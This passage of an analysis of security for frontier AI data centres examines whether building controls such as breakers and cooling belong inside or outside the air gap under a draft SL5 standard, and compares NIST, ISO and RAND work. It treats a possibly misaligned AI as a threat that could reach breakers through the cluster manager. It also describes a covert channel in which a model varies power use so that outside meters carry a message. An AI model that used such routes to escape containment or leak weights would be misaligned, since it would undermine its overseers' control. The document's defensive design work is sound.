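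As with a one-way gateway, vendors can't make repairs remotely, and staff have to carry in software updates. The SL5 draft also requires an escort for visiting technicians. Updates on removable media enter by the same route that Stuxnet and the 17 malware families in ESET's study used. The draft requires screening for data that enters the network, but it acknowledges that no available method reliably detects content that a capable attacker has designed to mislead an AI.

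Only staff at the site, or at another location that meets the SL5 rules, can monitor the building, which excludes a company's ordinary operations centre. Even the signal that calls the fire brigade would need its own path out of the Red Zone, preferably an alarm circuit that can't carry anything else.

The greatest weakness is that the AI and the building controls are on the same side of the air gap. The wider SL5 Network would be an especially bad place for a building management system, because AI-written experiments run there without full human review. The experiments run in confined environments that should keep them away from other equipment, but the building's safety would then depend on that software confinement.

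### Building controls outside the gap

If the BMS is in a Black Zone with an internet connection, as at many ordinary data centres, vendors can log in to repair equipment and staff elsewhere can watch the temperatures. The AI would have no network path to a breaker, but an intruder on the internet might. The attacks on US water systems in summer 2026 show that such intruders exist.

The servers and building systems also can no longer send each other alarms about leaks and pump failures, unless the operator adds fixed wires like those in the nuclear-style design discussed earlier.

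Some emergencies are easier to handle if the main breakers are in the Black Zone, because an electrician can then cut power to the servers without a top clearance or an escort. In a Red Zone, the same job might have to wait for two authorised people. In a note that the draft reproduces, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two-person approval when safety depends on an immediate response. The draft makes no exception for firefighters, but a facility would need to let them in at once and deal afterwards with what they had seen.

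| | Inside the gap, with the servers | Outside the gap, on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor access | In person, with an escort | Remote or in person |
| Monitoring | From SL5 locations only | From anywhere the operator allows |
| Leak inside a tray | Cluster manager can request isolation | Needs a separate wire or sensor |
| Cutting the power | Cleared or escorted staff | Any authorised electrician |
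| Most direct threat | AI on the servers | Intruders on the internet |

### A gap on each side

As an alternative to these two designs, an operator could give the building controls their own network, separate from both the internet and the servers. One-way gateways could send readings from that network to the cluster manager and to the company's ordinary operations centre.

The gateway to the servers would block commands from the AI and keep the weights from leaving by that route. The draft doesn't say whether its ban on external connections would allow such a gateway. The screening it requires for incoming data also seems too slow for a leak alarm, so the operator might need an exemption for short messages in a fixed format, such as a number between 0 and 100, which are much easier to check than documents.

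The readings could still leak a little information. A model that controlled how hard its servers worked could vary the building's power use, and someone watching the meters from outside might read a short message in the pattern. Sending hourly averages to the operations centre instead of live readings would make the leak much slower. Even with live readings, the leak wouldn't be a practical way to steal weights.

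Vendors would still have to visit in person, but they wouldn't need an escort with the highest clearance if they stayed out of the Red Zone. AI control of the cooling would still need a separate, less protected controller, as in the nuclear-style design. For a facility whose AI might be misaligned, this arrangement seems the best of the three, because the operator doesn't have to decide whether the AI or outsiders are the bigger danger.

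This separation is hardest to achieve in a rented building. In a colocation data centre, several companies lease space and share the electricity, cooling and network connections. Lawfare reports that these make up more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The landlord may run the building management system (BMS), and *The overlooked OT security risks in AI data centers*, from the security vendor Cyolo, points out that security teams can miss connections installed by landlords and contractors. An AI developer that rents would have to require the separation in its lease and check that it is in place.

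### What other standards cover

NIST has also begun work on AI data centres. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The draft was open for comment until 25 September 2026. It excludes the building and the operational technology (OT) for power and cooling, which it leaves to a separate effort.

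The draft recognises some of the risks. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on power or cooling could stop the computers, and that customers sharing a data centre might launch "malicious power/thermal attacks". The draft counts AI agents as insiders because they act autonomously. It recommends human approval for critical actions, though its examples concern deploying models rather than operating equipment.

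An older international standard for data centres has the opposite scope. ISO/IEC (2021) covers the facilities and infrastructure but excludes the choice of IT equipment, its software and its configuration. Another part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6*, covers intruders, fires and other hazards inside the building. An operator could follow both the NIST draft and the ISO/IEC series and still find little about the connection between the cluster manager and the BMS, because each leaves one end of that connection out of scope.

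The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It concludes that none was designed for this purpose, although many of their controls still apply. It lists OT among the gaps, because a capable state might attack a building's equipment. It warns that an intruder who takes over the management systems could spread across a whole cluster, and recommends giving those systems the strongest protection. This would also help protect the building, because the cluster manager is the most likely route to the breakers. But the near-term recommendations in its summary don't cover the building controls themselves.

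IAPS considers how an attacker could tamper with cooling or power systems before installation. An air gap would not keep out a device that the operator had bought and wired in. The SL5 draft has extensive rules on suppliers, but its specific requirements concentrate on AI chips. Extending the same inspections to pump controllers and breakers would be sensible.

Responsibility is unclear in the US government as well. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that data centres are not designated as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them or coordinating with the industry. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its facilities. The Task Force rightly lists the value of this self-certification as an open question, since an outside inspector would be more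 likely to check where the building's cables go.

Work on the missing part has started. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced a workshop in July whose topics included operational technology (OT) and building design. The programme (NIST, 2026) listed talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, protecting a facility's mechanical and electrical systems, and AI agents that manage liquid cooling.

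### Slower research and harder maintenance

The SL5 measures would slow research most inside the enclaves, where each code change would have to be tested and signed before it could run. A researcher examining a model's weights couldn't try an idea, look at the result and immediately run a revised version.

Training across several sites would be harder still. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model together almost in real time. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves couldn't connect to one another directly, and any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange training updates by hand once a day. They acknowledge that the rule might make distributed training infeasible and ask for alternatives.

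Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If each repair in a Red Zone takes two cleared people, and a third when a vendor is involved, staffing could limit how much of the facility is working. Staff with the highest clearance would also need to be rescreened every 13 months, and according to the draft, a private company probably cannot screen people well enough without government help.

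Some designers would respond by simplifying the facility. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, started from the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every feature that wasn't essential. Their design is a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, few people and a service that tolerates delays. They saw limited benefit in the usual method of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

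RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies a similar approach to sites that run models but don't train them. It proposes one-way gateways and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as intended, and says developers could build such sites now with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. Nevo also favours small pilots of this kind before full-scale SL5 facilities, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars.

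Having few people on site reduces the risk from human insiders, but it also leaves fewer people to cut the power. Comer and Young's design would be safer if it put the breakers and a small crew outside the most restricted area, where the crew could stop the servers without having access to the weights.

The strongest objection is that competing companies won't accept these burdens. Nevo himself argues that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, and that it bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model. The Task Force's answer is to prepare the parts that take a long time now and leave the disruptive rules until a company needs them. This is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the preparations include everything that would be hard to add later.

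Separate building controls belong on that list. A company could change its rules on escorts or signed code within six months, but moving breakers, running new cables and fitting leak sensors in a working data centre would probably take longer and interrupt the computers. IAPS notes that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Separate controls would also slow research much less than the enclaves, because researchers rarely need to operate building equipment.
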